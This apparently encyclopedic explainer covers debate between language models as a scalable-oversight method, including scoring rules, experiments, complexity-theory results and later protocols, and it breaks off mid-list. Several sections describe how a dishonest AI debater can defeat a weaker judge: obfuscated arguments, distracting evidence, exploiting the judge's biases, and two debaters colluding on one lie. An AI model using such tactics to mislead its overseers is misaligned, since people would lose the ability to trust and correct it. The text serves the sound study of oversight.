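# Debate between language models as a way to judge factual claims

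## What a judged debate over a factual claim consists of

In a debate between language models, two models argue over whether an answer is correct, and a judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The judge usually knows less than the debaters or is less capable. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Researchers have since tried it on reading comprehension, science questions, logic and computer code, and builders of fact-checking systems have adapted it to sort true claims from false ones.

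Debate is meant for cases where a model states something as fact and the reader has no practical way to check it. The evidence may run to thousands of pages or take a specialist to understand. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, described such problems as "beyond your practical capacity". The same difficulty arises in training, where developers commonly tune models on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training teaches the model to sound truthful, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out. Debate is one proposal within *scalable oversight*, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

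### One claim, two debaters and a judge

In an invented example, the claim is that by the end of 1962, no house in the town of Halvern drew its water through lead pipe. The judge is a journalist who has ten minutes for the task. The evidence is in several hundred pages of council records, which two copies of a strong model have read but the journalist has not. The organiser tells one copy to defend the claim and the other to oppose it.

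The journalist sees the claim, the arguments and the short passages the debaters quote. Software compares each quotation with the records and marks the ones that match word for word. The journalist can therefore trust that a marked quotation appears in the records, but not that the debater has interpreted it correctly.

Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. The defender quotes a council minute from October 1962 recording that workmen had removed the last lead mains. The opponent quotes a 1974 health report that counts about 400 houses supplied through lead pipes. Both documents are real but seem to conflict, so the journalist asks for another round. The defender replies that Halvern absorbed a neighbouring village in 1970, and suggests that the 400 houses stood there. The opponent quotes the report's next sentence, which places all of them inside the old town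 boundary, and adds that mains run under the street, so removing them leaves the pipes into the houses in place. The journalist stops the debate and puts the probability that the claim is false at 90%. If the journalist had heard only the defender, they would probably have wrongly accepted the claim because of the 1962 minute.

Each party's incentives depend on how it is scored. Michael and colleagues, who used people as both debaters and judges, gave the judge a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally puts on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The score is never above zero, and higher is better. The journalist would get log₂(0.9) − 0.05, or about −0.20, while a judge who stopped at once and said 50% would get −1. A debater's score is log₂ of the probability the judge puts on that debater's own answer, which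 here is −0.15 for the opponent and −3.32 for the defender. This rule doesn't directly reward a debater for telling the truth. Honesty helps a debater's score only if an equally well-informed adversary can expose a false argument more easily than a sound one.

When developers train models by debate, the verdict supplies the reward. Most experiments so far have instead prompted existing models to win. The experiments also vary in format. Michael and colleagues allowed 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, and let the judge decide when to stop. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three rounds, with 150 words per debater in each. The Halvern debaters have *assigned sides*, so each must defend a given answer whether or not it is true. In *open debate*, one debater picks its answer and the other must oppose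 it. In *proposer-critic debate*, the second debater may either oppose the answer or agree with it.

### Judged debate and group discussion

A *judged debate* has a separate judge who does not argue and who alone decides. Many papers also use the term "multi-agent debate" for *group discussion*, which works differently. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, for example, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model, usually three, answer a question separately, with no sides to defend and no outside judge. Each copy then read the others' answers and wrote a new one, and over the rounds the copies almost always converged on a single answer.

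Surveys often count judged debate and cooperative discussion together. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate. Of the 151 approaches in those studies, 52.3% left the decision to the group and 39.1% to a judge. The 39.1% probably overstates how common judged debate between opposed sides is, since some of the judges are moderators who write up a cooperative discussion.

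Du and colleagues raised accuracy on arithmetic problems from 67.0% for a single copy of a language model to 81.8% for three copies in discussion. The copies were equals pooling their attempts, with no weaker party to convince, so the result is poor evidence about whether a judge can pick out the truth when one of two able debaters is arguing for a falsehood.

### Where the debaters' advantage comes from

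A judge who could settle the claim alone would not need debaters, so an experiment has to give the debaters an advantage. One option is an *information gap*, where the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot, such as the Halvern records. Irving and colleagues suggested using greater knowledge as a stand-in for superior intelligence, because the models of 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks. An information gap is also practical because the experimenter can close it by giving the judge the documents, and so find out how well the judge could possibly have done.

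A *capability gap* means that the debaters are more able than the judge, whether or not they also have extra evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments before lay people or weaker models, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The debaters had no privileged access to the right answers. This kind of gap is closer to the situation that worries people about advanced AI, but it is harder to measure. Carro and colleagues inferred it from benchmark rankings, which cover many abilities at once and may be a poor measure of the ability a particular claim calls for.

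### Consultancy and direct answering

An accuracy figure for debate means little unless we know how accurate the same judge is without debate, so experiments use two comparisons. In *direct answering*, the judge answers without help. In *consultancy*, which Michael and colleagues introduced, a single model argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Experimenters assign this consultant the wrong answer half the time. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as this judge, although no deployed chatbot is instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

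Khan and colleagues ran all three conditions on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Model judges were right 48% of the time alone, 54% with a consultant and 76% after a debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time, respectively.

Debate beats both consultancy and the unaided judge there, but it can easily beat only one of them. Suppose a judge gets 80% of questions right alone. With a consultant, the same judge gets 95% right when the consultant defends the truth and 45% when it defends a falsehood, which averages to 70%. If the judge then scores 80% after debates, debate has beaten consultancy by ten points, but only because consultancy lowered the judge's accuracy. The judge does no better with debate than alone.

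Something like this happened to Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and consultant, debate beat consultancy on all types of task. It also beat direct answering where the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, except with the weakest judge. On text questions where everyone saw the same material, the results split by judge:

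- GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did worse.

Quanta Magazine's summary of the study by Kenton and colleagues, that debate "always led to more accuracy", is true only when debate is compared with consultancy, which they themselves called a weak baseline. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, preferred *open consultancy*, where the model defends the answer it reached itself.

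Comparing debate with direct answering can also make debate look more effective than it is. A judge who cannot read the story is close to guessing, so almost any relevant quotation will help. When only the debaters can read the story, a large gain over direct answering may come more from the quotations than from the arguments.

### Counting the judge's errors

A *false acceptance* occurs when the judge endorses a wrong answer, and a *false rejection* occurs when the judge rejects a right one. When the judge must choose between two answers, one of them right, every mistake is both. The two errors can occur separately when the judge rules on a single claim or proposed answer, as fact-checkers do, and they then have different consequences. Elasky and colleagues observe that in training, a false acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a false rejection only withholds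 a reward the model had earned.

*Accuracy*, the share of verdicts that are correct, hides this difference and is misleading when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. Fact-checking data are usually unbalanced. Most claims in *AVeriTeC* (2023), a widely used collection of real claims, are false because journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) used a sample of 100 of these claims, 66 of which were labelled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on this sample.

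The usual remedy is *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class of answer, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. For the class of right answers, for example, *precision* is the share of the answers the judge called right that really were right, and *recall* is the share of the right answers that the judge called right. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

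Suppose a model proposes 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Judge X accepts all 100. Judge Y checks them and rejects 14 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptances (of 20 wrong answers) | 20 | 6 |
| False rejections (of 80 right answers) | 0 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| F1 on right answers | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| F1 on wrong answers | 0 | 0.56 |
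| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 |

X scores slightly higher than Y on accuracy, even though X cannot tell right from wrong, but Y scores much higher on macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with whatever the model proposed, and that habit would raise accuracy wherever most proposals are right.

Macro-F1 still varies with the proportions of the classes, as *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows, so scores from datasets with different class balances are not strictly comparable. Two formulas also share the name. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) recommends the one above, because the other, which averages precision and recall over the classes before combining them, can give far too high a score to a judge with a strong bias towards one verdict.

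### What the protocols borrow, and the classical protocol

Much of the design comes from the courtroom. In common-law countries, each party has an advocate who tries to win within the rules, on the theory that two partisans will bring out evidence that a less interested investigator might miss. Debate protocols keep the opposed advocates and a form of cross-examination, in which each debater attacks the other's claims and, in some versions, the judge questions both. Michael and colleagues also let judges place burdens on a debater, much as a court assigns the burden of proof. They took seriously the standard complaints that adversarial justice favours the more skilful lawyer and that partisans distort the facts. Using the same model on both sides deals with the difference in skill but not with the distortion. An inquisitorial system, in which a neutral magistrate investigates, would require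 an AI that already seeks the truth, and producing one is the original problem. Some features of the research relate to competitive debating instead. Twelve of the 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' study came from the university's debate team. Irving and colleagues deliberately dropped the rule that debaters lose credit for leaving an argument unanswered, so in their 2018 game it is enough to refute one of the opponent's points.

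The *classical protocol* is that 2018 game together with the later versions that have mathematical proofs about when honesty is a winning strategy. In the original game, both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one, so the rules do not force either of them to lie. Most of the experiments described above instead assign sides, and they use models that were not trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training against the judge's verdicts has converged, and that their own debates between prompted models are a proxy for debates between models trained this way.

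## The original debate game and why the truthful side should win

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is *zero-sum*), so each tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

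For step 4, the paper suggests that the judge choose the debater who "said the most useful true thing". The debaters are meant to learn by *self-play*, the method behind the strongest Go programs, in which copies of a model play each other and training reinforces whatever wins. Only training requires the debate, so a user of the finished model can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

The central claim behind the game is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that might hold for some questions and judges but not others. If it holds, a debater who lies should lose to one who exposes the lie. They hope that at every *Nash equilibrium* (a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that training will find something close to an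 equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained without safety measures. Neither of these last two hopes follows from the central claim. Even if the game favours honesty between perfect players, training may never produce such players, which is why experiments like *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) matter.

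### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues use the question "Where should I go on vacation?" as an example. The first debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The second, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

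The debate ends when a debater expects no further statement to help, rather than when the judge feels sure. The judge might have felt sure of Bali until hearing about the passport, and then sure of Alaska until hearing about the expedited service.

The debaters never mentioned the beaches, the price of the flight or Alaska's summers. All the statements they could have made form a tree, with a branch for each possible next statement. The right answer depends on the whole tree, but the judge has seen only one path through it. That path is still informative because Alice chose her objection to win. If attacking the price would have succeeded where the passport objection failed, she should have made that attack, so the failure of her best objection is evidence that her others would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can get a fair idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching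 one game, without understanding the moves.

The inference is only as good as the debaters' foresight. If Alice raised the passport because she didn't think of a better objection, her defeat is weak evidence about the objections she missed. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for debate experiments with people in all the roles, acknowledges that answers will get worse when debaters predict badly. It expresses the hope that misleading the judge will at least still be a losing strategy when the two sides are well matched.

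The debaters must also stick to their answers. If Alice had responded to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Changing her mind would be reasonable in ordinary conversation, but allowing it in the game would let a debater escape every refutation by switching to a new answer.

### From P to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues studied how much a limited judge could learn from a debate using computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. *H* answers only "true" or "false".

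A judge working alone computes *H*(*q*), and the problems it can solve form the class P. Suppose a model can also give the judge supporting evidence *x*, such as a completed sudoku, which is much easier to check than to produce. The judge can then settle questions of the form ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), or "there is some *x* that *H* accepts", which form the class NP.

Next, Alice gets an opponent, Bob. She offers *x*, and he looks for a reply *y* that makes *H* reject it. Alice can win only if there is some *x* that *H* accepts whatever Bob replies, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for all").

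| Statements before the verdict | What optimal play decides | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) | P |
| One | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves is one example. Irving and colleagues proved that optimal debate can solve any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge chosen for that problem. The proof takes two lines because it uses the textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of the kind in the last row.

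The theorem lets the mathematician design *H* to suit the problem, which isn't possible with a human judge. It also assumes that *H* never makes a mistake and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They inferred from it that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what a system learns.

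A polynomial-length debate could still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts how many bits the judge has to inspect. In its construction, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation is a circuit of *s* logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits: log₂ *s* to learn which gate Bob means, one for the output Alice claimed and two for the gate's inputs. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits. The paper also proves that a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The judge reads less, but Alice still has to write out the whole computation and Bob still has to find the error.

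### Counting primes

In Irving and colleagues' worked example, the task is to count the primes up to 2ⁿ. The judge can test whether any one number is prime but cannot test all of them. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and the judge finds the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. They continue until the disputed range contains one number, which the judge tests.

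With numbers up to 16, the true count is six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims seven.

- Alice puts four primes in 1–8, which is right, and so three in 9–16. Bob disputes 9–16.
- Alice puts two in 9–12 and one in 13–16. Bob disputes 9–12, where the only prime is 11.
- Alice puts one in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob disputes 9–10.
- Alice says 9 is prime and 10 is not. Bob disputes 9.

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Alice loses. She could have placed the extra prime elsewhere, but her count had to include it somewhere, and each split halves the range that contains it. If she had said six, Bob could have disputed any range and her claim about the last number would still have been correct. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 splits, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cited needs roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a thousand trillion.

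At the end, though, the judge has tested one number and accepted a claim about all of them. That is reasonable only if Bob would have disputed a false half whenever there was one. If Bob is incompetent, or is helping Alice, he can dispute a half she counted correctly, and her false total will stand. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that the judge has to treat claims about huge computations as true until someone refutes them, and so has to assume that at least one debater is honest. A judge who instead weighs each claim on its merits is left with unverified counts. According to the essay, debate with that judge can solve only problems in NP, and the extra turns help expose dishonesty but add no computing power. Having to assume honesty is a serious difficulty early in training, when neither debater has yet earned the judge's trust.

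### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, four or six in total, and the judge favoured whichever of the two digits it scored higher. The researchers had trained the judge to recognise digits from the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

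| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The last column gives the main results. The column before it is closer to the judge's unaided task, because there the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Choosing the pixels by debate added 15 points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. The rest of the improvement came from making the liar name a digit in advance and stick to it, as Alice has to stick to Alaska. The researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked, so the liar could not lose by choosing a bad digit.

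Irving and colleagues explained the honest side's advantage by supposing that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. Still, the liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games, mostly by passing off other digits as an 8 or a 9. This was probably because the rules didn't let debaters reveal black pixels. An honest debater could otherwise have disproved an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

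The experiment is limited evidence about debates in language, because a revealed pixel is always genuine, whereas a sentence can be false, ambiguous or misleadingly selective. A search program chose each move by running 10,000 trial continuations with full access to the judge network, so the debaters had no rhetorical skill and had not learned to debate. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty wins when play is close to perfect and the players can look up the judge's reactions. It does not test whether a trained model would discover that honesty wins.

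Irving and colleagues also played an informal game with people, in which the debaters described a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog and each could reveal one pixel. The debaters could lie in their descriptions. If Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob might call it a blade of grass. Alice can then point out that grass would show green at the top or bottom edge of the rectangle, and Bob needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. The honest player usually won, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns against drawing strong conclusions from this. A judge could expose the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, because people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, though a language model might not. In an informal debate on theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and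 picked the liar, and the honest expert never realised what had gone wrong.

### What the argument takes for granted

Suppose both debaters see a coin land and the judge does not. One says heads and the other says tails. If nobody can show the judge the coin, the honest debater's skill will not help. Irving and colleagues used this case to explain why the evidence revealed in a debate must be impossible to fake. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from game theory. When opposed debaters can say anything without penalty, the judge may learn nothing from them, because they choose their messages only to persuade. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. The marked quotations in the Halvern debate and the single number in the prime-counting game both give the judge something reliable to check.

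The judge must then decide that last small step correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge might be able to check from its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Because Alice has named the *first* mistake, she can't switch to an earlier one when Bob defends the lemma. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this unsettling and did not claim to know whether people could do it reliably.

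*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares debate to an amplifier. If the judge's ability is above some threshold, debate extends their reasoning and corrects their biases. Below that threshold, the debaters' best strategy is to exploit the judge's biases, and debate makes them worse. The paper offers this as an intuition and acknowledges that the threshold could vary widely from question to question. If so, a judge's good record on one kind of claim would be weak evidence that they can judge another kind well.

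The honest debater also has to be able to find the flaw. In the prime-counting game, Bob must be able to count the primes himself to know which half is wrong. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, so Bob has nothing to point to even when he is right. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) still had to assume that obfuscated arguments would not be a problem, that human verdicts are reliable, and that training gets close to equilibrium. Later protocols try to weaken the first assumption, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes one in which honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

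### Questions on which honesty loses

A debate can be too short even when the judge is excellent and nobody can fake the evidence. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this with a simplified game called *feature debate*. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity *f* that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. They give answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, then take turns revealing one feature each for *N* rounds. The judge knows the prior probability of each possible world, updates correctly on each revealed feature and ends with an estimate *f̂*. The first debater's payoff is |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, so a debater does better when their own answer is closer to the judge's estimate and their opponent's is farther from it.

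If *f* depends on at most *N* features, the honest answer wins, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features without the other's help. With *N* + 1 features, the honest answer is no longer guaranteed to win, and for some questions the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a debate lasts five rounds and is about the true claim that ten features all equal 1, where each feature had an even chance of being 0 or 1. The honest debater reveals five of the features, while the liar uses every turn on irrelevant ones. The judge calculates that the other five have a 1 in 32 chance of all being 1, and so assigns a probability of about 3% to a true claim. Kovařík and Carey call such questions *unfair* because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

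Other debates are *unstable*. If the question is whether an odd or even number of features equal 1, the answer isn't settled until a debater reveals the last relevant feature. A judge who expects most features to be 0 will be confident after every round but will reverse their answer each time a debater reveals another 1.

The 2018 game could handle both examples. Alice would state that all ten features equal 1, and Bob would have to name one that doesn't. In the odd-or-even example, she could state the answer for each half of the list and let Bob dispute one, as with the primes. Feature debate allows neither move because the debaters can reveal only single features. The judge also ignores that the liar, who knew all ten values, never revealed a 0. Kovařík and Carey recognise both limits, and they think claims about more than one feature at a time are probably critical to making debate work.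 The results are better read as a warning about debates that only trade pieces of evidence than as a refutation of the original proposal.

Their example of *distracting evidence* is harder to dismiss. The liar reveals a real but unlikely problem with the true answer, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. An equally unlikely fact solves the problem, but the honest debater has to use at least one turn to explain it. If the liar has enough such problems to raise, they can fill the whole debate. The rule that refuting one point is enough doesn't prevent this, because everything the liar revealed was true.

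Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order of speaking changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In their model, the error is at least half the difference between the judge's final estimates under the two orders. This test would catch the debates in which a confident judge keeps reversing, but it would miss the unfair one, where the judge ends at 3% whoever speaks first. It would also miss the odd-or-even question when each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the debate is too short for either side to reveal every relevant feature alone, because the judge then ends at 50% under both orders.

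Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence, so that its effect on the odds doesn't depend on the other facts. Both sides then do best by playing their strongest facts, and the speaking order makes no difference. The verdict can still be wrong if the debate stops early. Suppose the odds start even, ten facts each double the odds in favour of a claim, and one fact divides them by eight. All the evidence together makes the odds 128 to 1 in favour. In a two-round debate, the supporter plays two doublings and the opponent plays the one strong fact, which leaves odds of 2 to 1 against because the supporter has no time to present the other eight facts. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) also starts from the idea that the right side usually has more and better arguments available, but it designs the rule for picking a winner so that the judge can gauge how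 many arguments each side could have used.

### The doubts in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues had already worried about how to combine many pieces of evidence. They proposed that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the pieces combine simply, as the primes do by addition, but they could not say whether it works in general.

They had no good protocol for random processes. If a long simulation follows fixed rules, Alice can state its condition at the halfway point and Bob can dispute one half, as with the primes. But if each step involves chance, Alice can choose the chance events to suit her. No single toss in a run of a hundred heads is suspicious, so a judge who examines one step will see nothing wrong, even though the whole run is extremely improbable.

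Debate cannot settle some questions, and on those the judge should reward a debater who shows that no one can answer the question in the time available. But if pleading ignorance always won, debate would be useless. The developers would notice a model that pleaded ignorance too often, but they might not notice one that answered confidently when it should have pleaded ignorance, if its opponent could not win by pointing that out.

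During training, two debaters might learn to be honest and, with no lies to catch, lose the habit of spotting them. A debater that started lying again could then win. Debate might also take more model capacity than answering directly, in which case developers could prefer a less safe method that needs less capacity. Human judges might simply believe whichever side tells them what they already think.

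Irving and colleagues also concede that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but this seemed worse to them because, with no independent test of honesty, the two could earn the reward by agreeing on the same lie. A strictly competitive game at least gives each debater a reason to expose the other, as long as the two are closely matched. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute.

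## Protocols for arguments too long to check in full

A liar can also win without being the stronger debater. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) ran debates on physics questions with people as debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument even when both sides knew its conclusion was false. Most theoretical work on debate since then has tried to solve this problem.

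### A flaw that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that factors exist. Alice claims that there are none. She picks a number *X* of a suitable size and splits her claim in two: there is no factor below *X*, and there is none above it. At least one part must be false, but Bob can't reliably tell which without factoring the number, and no published method can do that in a feasible time. If he guesses wrong, Alice defends a true statement and wins, and if he guesses right, she splits the range again. When one half is false each time, Bob has only about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row.

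Bob can tell the judge that some step must be wrong even though he doesn't know which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, honest argument. A judge who ignores such complaints will accept false claims backed by obfuscated arguments, but upholding them would make every long argument lose, including the sound ones. Checking a few steps at random hardly helps, because nearly every step of an obfuscated argument is correct.

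Barnes and Christiano did not think RSA-2048 would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and stop treating Bob's silence as a sign that Alice is right. The judge had no such clue in their physics examples, which included a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. They reported that they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, but did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side.

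The liar can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. They choose a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argue that the claim implies the answer, and repeat. Eventually, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false premises to support the false answer.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can show that an argument is sound only if random checking would find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be small enough to search, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. The first repair relies on the argument being small, and the later ones rely on it being robust.

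### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) prevents obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. As in the logic-gate construction, the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. In this protocol, that check requires at most one human judgement. Alice therefore can't hide a flaw in a part she hasn't yet explained. For RSA-2048, she would have to write an entry for every possible factor, so she would never finish.

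The PSPACE result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In *doubly-efficient debate*, the honest debater needs only slightly more computing time than the task takes, and still wins against a liar with unlimited power. The judge needs far less time than either debater.

People do not always agree about a step, so the paper also gives a protocol for uncertain judgements. In its example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and says three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

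If Bob lets the figure stand, the debaters draw the answer at random with those odds. Each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep the fractional part. The numbers come from separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, so neither side can see the other's number first. The result is therefore random if either number is. This prevents Alice from choosing the chance events to suit her, which was the difficulty with random processes in the 2018 game.

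Small errors in the odds could still add up over thousands of steps. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probability of each judgement shifts by at most *δ*, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *Kδ*, where *K* limits how far errors can spread. The number of ratings needed for the disputed step then depends on *K* and not on the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the published formula gives millions of ratings, so the theorem is useful for showing how the number of ratings grows, but not for estimating how many a real debate would need.

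The protocol assumes that people judge single steps reliably, that the debaters can predict those judgements accurately, and that the complete, human-checkable argument is short enough to write. The last assumption is often the hardest to meet, because a model may know an answer through shortcuts it learned in training that take far longer to explain than to use. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only the debaters can judge, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full version has a million steps. Letting Bob choose one of the first 1,000 steps and having Alice expand only that one would reduce the total to 2,000, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this brings back the earlier problem. Alice can include steps that neither debater knows how to settle and get exactly one of them wrong, and Bob won't know which to choose.

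### How much the judge has to read

The judge does comparatively little work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026), the source of the figure of 23 bits for a million logic gates, defines the *Debate Query Complexity* of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. These bits can come from the debaters' transcript or the original data. The debaters can write as much as they like, because the measure counts only what the judge reads.

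They also proved a minimum for the number of bits the judge must read. After reading a bit, the judge can go to one of two places depending on its value, so a judge who reads *ℓ* bits has fewer than 2^*ℓ* places where they could ever look. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the data, these places must include every bit, so *ℓ* must be at least log₂ *n*, or about 20 for a million bits. Letting the judge choose where to look at random and be wrong a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

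These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens with weaker debaters, and whether debates between real language models would need so little reading. An obfuscated argument leaves Bob unable to say where the judge should look, although it doesn't give the judge more to read. A protocol that deals with obfuscation therefore has to make Bob's job easier.

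### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and still splits the claim into parts. Bob is the *estimator* and says how likely the parts are to be true. The full paper, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, sets out these rules:

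1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into parts. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false parts, which also fixes a probability for each part.
3. Alice chooses one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that part in the same way, and they continue for a fixed number of levels.
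5. At the bottom, a person judges the one small claim that remains.

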